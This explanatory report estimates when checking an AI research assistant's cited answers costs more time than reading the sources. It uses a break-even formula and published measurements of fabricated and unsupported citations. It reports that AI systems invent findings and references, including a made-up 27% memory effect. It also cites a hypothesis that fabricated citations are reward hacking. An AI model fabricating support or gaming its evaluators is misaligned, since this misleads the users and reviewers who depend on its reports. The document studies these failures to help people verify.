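# When checking an AI research assistant's answer takes longer than reading the source

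## What does checking an AI answer involve?

AI research assistants use language models to answer questions about literature or documents, usually with citations. They work in minutes, but some of what they write is wrong. A citation may not lead to any source, or it may lead to a paper that doesn't contain what the assistant attributed to it. Users who intend to rely on an answer therefore have to check it. Verification time is the time a person spends on this, including finding and opening the sources. If it is long enough, the user would have been better off just reading the source.

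In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to summarise a paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the paper, as he explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026). *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018), the paper in question, describes poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. Illingworth and Jack interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019.

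The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and Illingworth says a number like 27% "is the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". If the paper had been someone else's, he could not have told from the summary alone whether it was accurate. He was using the top model of the time and has found later ones much better, though that is one user's impression.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

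A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its makers first fit it to a very large collection of documents (pretraining) and then refine it (post-training). The finished model has only the patterns that training left in its numerical settings, with no library of those documents to look things up in.

Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the text of the paper. If he did not, and Claude did not search for it, Claude would have had little more to work from than the title and the usual form of an abstract, which often includes a percentage.

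Language models learn some patterns far more easily than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent rules. A pet's birthday follows no rule, so a model without data on the date can only guess. The technical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), derives a mathematical bound from this idea. It uses a hypothetical test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to sort them. For a model fresh from pretraining, the rate at which it generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it missorts statements in that test. Misspellings are easier to sort out than arbitrary facts, so a model can write a faultless sentence around a date it has guessed.

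Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer science dissertation, but all three were wrong.

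In human writing, an exact figure usually means that somebody looked it up, so readers have some reason to trust polish. A language model can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one. Long reports make misplaced trust more likely. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these tools, warned that a long, assured report with section titles and references can make a tool look as capable as a researcher with a doctorate when it is not.

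### Retrieval and the two kinds of assistant

Because a model has no library to consult, developers usually add retrieval, which searches a collection of documents or the web and places the results in the model's input. The model can then use and cite that text as it writes. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training when it doesn't search, and can cite current web pages when it does. Search is now available to all of ChatGPT's models by default.

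A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Many retrieval systems convert each text into a long list of numbers and return the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this closeness reflects a shared topic, not evidence for a claim. A search for the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. The model reads the retrieved text, so it may well detect a mismatch. If it doesn't, the citation will look right at a glance.

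Some assistants read only what the user supplies. One is Google's Gemini Notebook, which was called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, its chat answers draw only on the documents in the notebook and cite them with direct quotations. The user can hover over a citation to read the quoted text, or select it to see the passage in the original document.

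A deep research system finds the material itself, searching many sources over several steps, and writes a long cited report. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), says such systems go beyond single prompts and standard retrieval because they combine a model's reasoning with tools such as search engines to carry out open-ended tasks. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user states the outcome wanted, edits a proposed research plan and then waits for a report with a list of sources and a history of the search. At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a synthesis of hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. The two kinds of product are converging, as Gemini Notebook has experimental functions that search the web and ChatGPT's deep research also reads uploaded files.

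A user who uploaded a paper already has the source open, but a deep research report may rest on documents the user has never seen, and its text may have been rewritten several times. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems and found that all three divide the work among agents in the same way, each agent being a model with its own task. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. They compare the process to a game of telephone, since both the content and the citations can change each time one agent passes them to the next.

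### How an answer can fail

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Some are entirely invented. Others are harder to spot, such as those with some corrupted details or with an identifier that belongs to another work. Both types appear in a taxonomy by Ansari (2026), which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises.

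An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of deep research systems on academic surveys, distinguishes this failure from fabrication. One of its examples comes from OpenAI's system. A researcher named Kulkarni had published on the subject, but that paper was missing from the generated report's references.

A claim with no citation may be false, or it may be sound but have lost its source while the report was being written. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. An agent may drop the citation from a well-cited note, or it may build on a note that never had one. It may also merge material from two sources and keep the citation for only one, which leaves part of the sentence uncited. The reader of the finished report cannot tell which of these happened.

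Another error is a wrong inference from a sound source, which Illingworth now meets more often than invention. The summary may present a correlation as a cause, or a paper's stated limitation as a key finding. This error overlaps with the unsupported citation, since a paper that reports a correlation does not support a causal claim either. But with a wrong inference, the paper is on the right subject and the numbers match, so a quick look seems to confirm the claim.

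An omission is relevant information in the source that the answer leaves out. Willison worried about a broader kind of omission, where the tool misses crucial details because its searches never found them.

### One check, step by step

Rasheed and colleagues say the main work of checking is "tracing" rather than reading, which means working out which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the evidence conflicts. The claim about poetry and memory is short enough to trace in full.

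The checker first splits the AI's sentence into claims that a source could confirm or refute separately, since one could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, "The paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%" contains at least three claims: the study measured memory, memory improved by 27%, and poetry caused the improvement.

Finding the source was trivial here because Illingworth had chosen the paper. In a cited report, the reader follows each marker to a reference, and at this step notices claims with no citation. It can also be unclear which sentences a marker covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote software that extracts claims and citations from AI reports. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and a human reader has to make a similar guess. Asking the assistant for the source of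 each claim and the exact sentence behind it can help. Illingworth offers a prompt for this, but warns that the tool can invent both the source and the sentence.

The page the assistant used may also not be the original source of the claim. Bayesian Spectacles' *There is No Such Thing as Forgetting (Says an English Opium-Eater)* describes a Thomas De Quincey quotation that Claude supplied, beginning "There is no such thing as ultimate forgetting". De Quincey's own passage is longer and worded differently. When the blogger asked about the discrepancy, Claude attributed it to a condensed paraphrase on a quotation website. A model's account of its own error is weak evidence, but if this account is right, a checker who stopped at that website would have found the words exactly as quoted.

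Next the checker confirms that the source exists by looking up its title, authors, year and identifier and checking that they all belong to one record. This exposes fabricated references, including those that mix real and false details. *Rhyme and reason* does exist, in volume 19 of the journal *Climate Risk Management*, though it is dated 2018 and the summary says 2019. A failed lookup is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems, because a link can break or lead to a paywall. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a study of AI agents on biomedical questions, at first counted records as missing when the database had only rejected requests because there were too many. It also warns against the opposite mistake: "Existence is not correctness". A real paper can still be the wrong one for the claim, and the checker has not yet tested for that.

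To find out, the checker has to locate the passage. A search of the paper for "27%" finds nothing. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because the number may be in an image or a supplement, or written out in words.

So the checker reads for context, and here the methods section is enough. Illingworth and Jack selected five poems and analysed them using interpretive phenomenology, a qualitative approach to how people experience the world. They state that they did not try to demonstrate any change in behaviour. A study designed this way cannot produce a percentage effect on memory, so the checker can stop without reading all ten pages. If the claim had been true, one sentence in the results might have confirmed it. A false claim can easily take longer to check, because the checker has to keep reading until something rules it out.

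Reading the paragraph around a cited sentence also helps reveal wrong inferences, because it usually shows whether the sentence describes a hypothesis, another team's result or a finding that holds for only one subgroup.

After finding the relevant passage, the checker judges whether it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues' automated evaluator fails a citation if the source contradicts the facts, does not contain them, or leaves the matter uncertain. A human checker has reason to distinguish these outcomes, because they call for different corrections. This step exposes the remaining unsupported citations and wrong inferences, and it requires the most expertise. Anyone can see that a number is missing, but seeing that a study with no comparison group cannot support the word "causes" takes some knowledge of the field.

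Last, the checker corrects or discards the claim. In these examples, the checker corrects the year and removes the memory effect, along with anything in the answer that relied on it. An overclaim can often be kept in a weaker form, with "is associated with" in place of "causes". A true statement with the wrong reference needs a new source, so the checker has to search again.

All of these steps start from a sentence in the answer, so they can miss what the answer leaves out. A user who reads widely around a passage may find a caveat that the answer dropped, but following the citations will not turn up a study that the assistant never retrieved. The user has to run an independent search to find such a study, and has to read a paper to be sure that the answer's account of it omits nothing important.

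## When does checking cost more than reading the source?

Checking the sentence about poetry and memory took several steps, including reading part of a methods section. An answer may contain dozens of such claims, and each takes time to check. With enough claims, prompting the assistant and checking its answer takes as long as doing the work unaided. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of this break-even point.

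### The break-even formula

Let R be the minutes a person needs to do the work unaided. With an assistant, the same person spends G minutes writing the prompt and reading the answer. Time when the assistant runs and the user does something else doesn't count. The answer contains n claims that matter to the user. Each takes v minutes to check, a share p of them are wrong, and each wrong one takes r minutes to repair. The average claim then costs v + pr minutes, and the whole job takes

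G + n(v + pr).

Setting this equal to R and solving for n gives the break-even number of claims:

n* = (R − G) / (v + pr).

With fewer claims than n*, the assistant saves time. With more, reading the source would have been quicker.

The values in this table are illustrative, with R at 60 minutes, G at 5 and r at 10 throughout.

| Case | v (minutes) | p | Cost per claim (minutes) | Break-even n* |
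|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | about 18 |
| More errors | 2 | 0.4 | 6 | about 9 |
| Faster checks | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | about 27 |
| No errors at all | 2 | 0 | 2 | about 27 |

With these numbers, halving the time per check helps exactly as much as eliminating every error. A user who checks everything spends time on the checks whether or not there are errors to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, states that in general the speedup cannot exceed the unaided time divided by the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, however good the AI is.

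The formula simplifies by treating v as a constant. A reader has to open and become familiar with each paper only once, so eighteen claims about one paper take less time to check than eighteen claims about eighteen papers. False claims also tend to take longer to check than true ones, so v probably rises with p.

In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, OpenAI put measured times into a similar formula. Experts estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average to do a task. Assessing a model's version took them 109 minutes. The formula adds the model's running time to the review time, plus the time for a complete redo whenever the expert did not prefer the model's work to a human's. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in 12.5% of comparisons, which made the AI-assisted process slower than unaided work, at 0.87 times the speed. They preferred GPT-5's work in 39%, which raised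 the speed to 1.12 times that of unaided work. These figures imply that a model had to win about 28% of comparisons to break even. Both models are now old, but review time depends on people and may not have fallen since.

The redo assumption is harsh, because an expert can often use a draft that is slightly worse than a human's, or fix it without starting over. Lijo varied the amount of repair from none to a full redo and got a range of 1.12 to 3.56 times for GPT-5. The upper figure assumes that no draft needs repair, so review time is nearly all that limits it.

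### Three tasks

A researcher who wants the main points of a short paper in a familiar field might need 20 minutes to read it. With the other starting values unchanged, the break-even point falls to five claims. One sentence about poetry contained three claims, so a one-paragraph summary could easily contain more than five. Experts also read papers in their own field quickly, which leaves the assistant little time to save.

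An assistant is much more useful for finding one figure in a long document. Finding it by hand might take an hour, while the assistant's answer is a single claim with a page number. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and each wrong answer means doing the whole search by hand, the expected time is 5 + 2 + 0.1 × 60, or 13 minutes. The assistant could be wrong almost nine times in ten before the user lost time on average. This assumes that looking at the cited page is enough to check the answer. If the document revises the figure 200 pages later, the user will confirm an outdated number.

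Screening 400 papers for a question takes 20 hours at three minutes each. If an assistant does the screening and returns 20 relevant papers, confirming that those 20 belong takes about an hour, so a user who just needs some good papers to start from saves nearly all of the 20 hours. A user who has to be sure that nothing relevant is missing saves almost no time, because they must also screen the 380 papers the assistant excluded.

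Ahuja (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Checking Problem* after testing four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. Even if a person reviews all its output, a tool is worth using when checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as in copying fixed fields from a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Ahuja measured the share of output that needs review but not how long the review takes, so the timed studies of data extraction later in this report test the conclusion more directly.

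### Why omissions can require the full reading

Like the step-by-step check described earlier, the formula accounts for the claims in an answer but not for what the answer leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can omit a decision, condition or quantity the reader needed even when the source supports every sentence in it.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for omissions in AI summaries of hospital records. It explains that this is difficult because there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". The checker has to review the record, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the summary covers them. That review is the reading the summary was supposed to replace. If R consists mostly of reading, a full check for omissions takes about R. The total is then at least G + R, and reducing the number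 of claims will not bring it below R. The assistant can still save time where much of the unaided work is writing, as when a doctor has to produce a summary and not just understand the record.

In AI summaries of medical records, omissions seem to be at least as common as hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. TechTarget reported that physicians who reviewed 100 AI-written hospital summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. These rates depend heavily on what the reviewers thought a summary should contain. Patient records are also long and repetitive, so error rates for summaries of research papers may be higher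 or lower.

A checklist can reduce the reading. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI models that review clinical notes, and suspected that the question "is anything missing?" gives a reviewer nothing specific to check. The models detected more omissions when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Somebody checking the summary of a drug trial could do much the same with a standard list covering the number of participants, how many dropped out, the side effects and who paid for the trial. Looking these up takes minutes. But the list only finds the kinds of omission that somebody expected, and the most important caveat may be specific to that paper.

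People may be better than AI reviewers at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues mention an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. This is encouraging for the accuracy of human review, but it doesn't shorten the reading.

### What a partial check establishes

Many users will check a few claims and, if those hold up, trust the rest. Suppose a user picks k claims at random and all of them turn out to be correct. If a share q of all the claims were wrong, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^k. The value of q that makes this probability 5% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

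q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

After 10 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%. After 30 the bound is 9.5%, and after 300 it is 1%. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/k, where k is the number of clean checks. At two minutes per check, 30 checks take an hour, as long as it took to read the source in the first example. Checking 300 claims would take ten hours.

The calculation holds only if the claims to check are chosen at random. Finding no errors in ten claims from the first page of a report, or in ten whose links happened to open, gives little evidence about the other claims.

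The simple formula also assumes that the set of claims is large. In a short answer, each check covers a noticeable share of the claims, so the true bound is tighter. If an answer has 18 claims and 10 randomly chosen ones are correct, the exact calculation rules out more than three errors among the remaining eight. Three errors would be 17% of the answer's claims, compared with the 26% limit from the simple formula.

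Finally, the bound holds only if the checker catches every wrong claim. If the checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles, and 10 clean checks are consistent with an error rate as high as about 52%.

The same reasoning applies to the 380 excluded papers. Suppose the user spends three hours screening a random sample of 60 and finds that the assistant was right to exclude all 60. As many as 17 relevant papers could still be among the other 320, compared with the 20 the assistant found.

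Sometimes the user needs to know whether a report contains any errors at all, rather than its error rate, because a single wrong claim may be enough to spoil it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how well checking only some of the claims protects against this. In their example, a text is equally likely to be free of errors or to contain exactly two. Five random checks miss both errors 22% of the time if the text has 10 claims, and 88% of the time if it has 80. If the longer text passes, the probability that it is free of errors rises only from 50% to 53%. Raising it to 80% requires checking 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Padding a report with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass the same number of checks, and makes passing weaker evidence that the report is free of errors. This is a reason to ask an assistant for a short answer.

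The claims in a report are seldom equally important, though Bańka and Chudziak treat them that way. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and its conclusion depends on four of them. Checking those four takes eight minutes and tests what the user will rely on. A random sample of ten takes longer and has a one in four chance of including any given one of them. But the targeted check provides no bound for the other 36 claims, because the user didn't choose the four at random. The user also relies on the report's account of what its conclusion depends on, so the check will miss any objection the report omits.

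The assistant's stated confidence is another possible guide to what needs checking. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no confidence levels, since they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tools cited passages and stated their confidence, reviewers could start with the least confident items, and the share needing review fell to 49%. The remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. But stated confidence was almost useless for telling right from wrong in summaries of long public filings, the task closest to what an AI research assistant does.

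If an assistant is accurate enough, checking its work takes more time than it saves. Lijo calculates the threshold for a case where finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours later. In that case, checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant's error rate is below that threshold, a user would have to check 352 drafts on the same kind of task and find no errors. Hardly any individual user will have such a record.

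### Does a checker have to reconstruct the reasoning?

So far v has been a couple of minutes, but Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that it is far higher for the work researchers would most like to delegate. In "vibe researching", a researcher sets the direction and AI agents do most of the labour. To judge a piece of reasoning, they say, the checker must first work out what it was meant to do, then follow each step, and then decide whether any departure is a harmless variation or a mistake. The effort grows with the length of the output and the depth of inference in it, because a checker who skips a level can miss errors that compound. Somebody who does the work unaided builds up this understanding along the way. In a summary table, Feng and Liu conclude that reviewing an agent's output takes as much effort as producing it.

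The argument is plausible, but Feng and Liu offer no timings for it, and their main example doesn't quite fit the conclusion. They say that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, but concede that writing one takes longer. If so, the reviewer still finishes sooner, though perhaps more tired. The break-even formula is based on minutes, so it would favour the assistant here.

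There are also many problems where a checker can ignore the reasoning completely. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a checker can test a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying the two numbers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this gap to two older ideas: the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one.

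Searching the literature can also take longer than checking the result. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers can take hundreds of web pages to find, but a proposed answer is often quick to test against the conditions in the question. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the AI model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. A model's tool calls don't measure how long a person would take, but a reduction of about three quarters suggests that checking an answer doesn't always take as much work as finding it.

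In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and so does following somebody else's data-processing code. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes any competition problem easy to mark, and a good set of tests makes code quick to check without reading it line by line.

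Feng and Liu's argument therefore seems right for a narrower class of work, where the only way to test the result is to check the reasoning behind it. "Which trial enrolled 312 patients in Norway?" is hard to answer but easy to confirm. If the answer to "Is there any trial of this drug in children?" is yes, one paper confirms it, but if the answer is no, the checker has to repeat the search. "Does the evidence favour this treatment?" is the hardest of the three to confirm, because the answer depends on which studies the assistant chose, how it weighed them and how it judged their weaknesses. A checker can confirm every quotation in such an answer without learning whether the conclusion follows.

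How an argument is written down also affects how much work it takes to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, agrees that checkers have to reconstruct arguments, but blames the format. Authors turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, and every reader who wants to verify the paper must rebuild that network. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, so that a checker can inspect one link at a time. If an AI assistant produced something similar with its answers, v might fall even for difficult questions. Ma has built a prototype, but has not measured whether it makes checking easier. The network also wouldn't include any evidence that its author left out.

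### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for mistakes left in the finished work. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to prepare a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes with the wrong figures still in it. The second analyst saves more time, but someone else will have to deal with the errors. Lijo suggests calculating how long an error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Unaided readers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison has to count errors made with and without the tool.

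The person who saves time may not be the one harmed by the errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in skill at finding errors can abruptly change which option is best for the worker. It may be rational for workers who are poor at checking to stop checking, even though their employer ends up with worse work than before. Using a single value of v for everyone hides these differences between workers.

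Researchers also learn things from reading that they weren't looking for. Feng and Liu note that researchers have long seen routine work as helping them develop the intuition their creative work depends on. They warn that somebody who approves an agent's output without engaging with it will struggle to answer questions about the work or extend it, and they advise researchers to read the key papers themselves. For those papers, an AI summary adds prompting and checking time to the hour of reading, unless it makes the reading faster. An hour's reading can also help answer several questions. If a researcher will use a paper for six questions, the reading takes ten minutes per question, and at the starting values an assistant's answer would break even at fewer than two claims.

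## How often do citations in AI research reports fail?

The break-even point depends on p, the share of claims that are wrong, and the values of p used so far were only illustrative. Researchers have measured something close to p by counting how often citations fail. Assistants that search the web now usually fabricate fewer than one in ten of their references. Citations that don't support the claim are much more common. In tests published in 2026, about 15% to 60% of cited claims failed a check against their sources, depending on the system and how strict the check was.

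### Fabricated references

Early chatbots had no search and invented many of their references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives reported rates of 55% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 18% for its successor, GPT-4.

Later models still invent references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 to list references in 40 fields of computer science. Some requests allowed web search. Software looked up each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and rejected those with no close match. About half of the 332,000 references failed. The failure rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's, with GPT-5 at 51%. The researchers rechecked 400 of the failures by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

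*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed. The models had to supply the missing reference without web search. Software searched four indexes for each title the models gave, and a person reviewed the possible matches. In 55% of 24,518 responses, the model cited a paper that none of the indexes contained. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35% of their responses.

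Many of the other responses got details wrong. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the rest. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 55% of its responses.

Assistants that search do much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links in answers from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems, most of them built on models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Of the two deep research systems, OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5% and Google's, which cited almost three times as many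 links per question, had a rate of 13.3%. Some of the sources may still be real, since a model can attach a wrong address to a real page.

Some specialised systems almost never invent citations. *BizSage* (2026) describes a business research system whose developers looked up all 894 of its citations in a bibliographic database and reviewed the unmatched ones by hand. They found no invented works, compared with five and two from two competing systems. But *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 AI-written papers and found that up to 21% of references were hallucinated. Some invented references also reach published papers. An audit cited in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) found that by early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 contained at least one.

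### Unsupported citations

In the first large test of AI search engines, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people compare the answers of four products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, with the pages they cited. They found that 74.5% of citations supported at least one claim in the sentence they accompanied (this report calls this share citation precision). Only 51.5% of sentences had all their claims supported by their citations (citation coverage).

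Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automated checker that uses GPT-4 as the judge, and ran it on answers to 1,200 medical questions. In January 2024, about 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4 with web search were not supported by any source it cited.

To test whether GPT-4 could be trusted as a judge, the researchers asked three doctors to assess 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a doctor on this task, though the doctors' disagreements also show that the right verdict was sometimes a matter of opinion.

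Legal research tools also hallucinate, even though they search databases of real cases. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, reports that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Their reviewers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so these rates are not directly comparable with error rates for single citations.

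By 2026, researchers were testing systems that wrote long reports. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, then had a model judge the citations after people reviewed a sample of its judgments. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of cited claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48%.

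*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial deep research products from 2025. Each product wrote investment reports on 25 large American companies. Each report followed the format of one of two financial research firms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each claim with its cited page, and GPT-4o searched for the source when the page's text could not be extracted. The table gives rounded percentages of claims, with results for the first firm's format before the slash and the second's after it.

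| Product | Supported | Not supported | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86 / 83 | 11 / 11 | 3 / 6 |
| Perplexity | 76 / 81 | 19 / 17 | 6 / 2 |
| Gemini | 70 / 45 | 17 / 12 | 13 / 43 |
| Grok | 53 / 41 | 34 / 46 | 13 / 14 |

In their discussion, Haque and colleagues say that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. That matches the results for OpenAI's product, and for Perplexity's in one format, but the full range of results is 14% to 59%.

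An unsupported claim can still be true. One report stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, which other evidence confirmed, but the cited page did not mention the number of shares. A reader who wants to use the figure still has to find a source for it, so such claims count toward p. With the starting values from the previous section, the break-even point is about 16 claims when p is 14% and about seven when p is 59%.

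The newest results are from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which collected reports from nine systems on 40 questions around September 2026 and used GPT-5.5 to score them. ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100 on evidence quality, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini's deep research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores combine ratings with comparisons between reports, so a score of 86 does not mean that 14% of citations failed. GPT-5.5's preferences on evidence matched a human reviewer's in only 59% of 80 comparisons, the lowest rate among the five qualities tested. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but a 40-point gap is probably real.

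### Have both kinds become rarer?

Fabrication has become rarer, although the figures above rise from 18% with GPT-4 to 35% with the models of 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, and the later one was probably harder. Topaz and colleagues required a reference that fitted a given passage, while a model that chooses its own references can stick to famous papers.

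Comparing models within a single test is fairer. In the biomedical test, GPT-4o, released in 2024, named a real paper with a working identifier in 47% of responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 were about equal on this measure, at 77% and 78%, but Sonnet got every detail correct in 20% of responses and Opus in 55%. Topaz and colleagues point out that more recent training data may explain part of the improvement.

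Search seems to have helped even more than newer models have. In the SourceCheckup test, models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search had already stopped inventing links by the start of 2024. Search helps because a system can copy an address from its results instead of producing one from memory.

A correct address doesn't ensure that the page supports the claim, and there is no sign that unsupported citations have fallen as much. In SourceCheckup's 2024 test, GPT-4 with search failed to support about 30% of its statements. Two years later, the leading models in Onweller and colleagues' test failed to support 23% to 61% of cited claims. These results don't show that assistants have become worse, because SourceCheckup asked for short answers and accepted a statement if any source in the answer supported it, whereas the later test checked claims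 in long reports against the particular pages cited for them. None of these studies ran the same test on assistants from both 2023 and 2026, so assistants may have improved somewhat without these figures showing it.

A citation to a real work may still be off topic. About 40% of the valid citations from InternAgent-1.5, a competitor in *BizSage*, came from unrelated fields. The system would still get a nearly perfect score on a test that only looks for invented works.

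Training may be part of the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* hypothesizes that training rewards answers that look well supported. An evaluator who doesn't look up a reference cannot tell a fabricated one from a real one, and looking them up takes a lot of work. If the hypothesis is right, larger models alone will not end fabrication. The reasoning would apply even more to unsupported citations, because an evaluator could open the link, see a page on the right topic and still reward the answer.

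### Where the errors enter a report

Onweller and colleagues found that more searching produced reports that were less well supported. They varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

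Hirsch and colleagues looked for the source of such errors inside three open-source deep research systems, using 20 research questions. They compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, to tell new errors from inherited ones. GPT-5 mini did the judging. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, it chose the same label as they did 76% of the time, from six options.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the documents found by a search made errors in 62% of its sampled sentences. The rate was 71% for the researcher agent, which writes the notes; 22% for the planner, which drafts the outline; and 31% for the orchestrator, which writes the final report.

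Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. This is possible because many of the notes never reach the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, sentences not fully supported by anything it had received. The rest were citation errors.

Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original passages instead of the researcher's notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5% without reducing the quality of the reports, but most of the errors remained.

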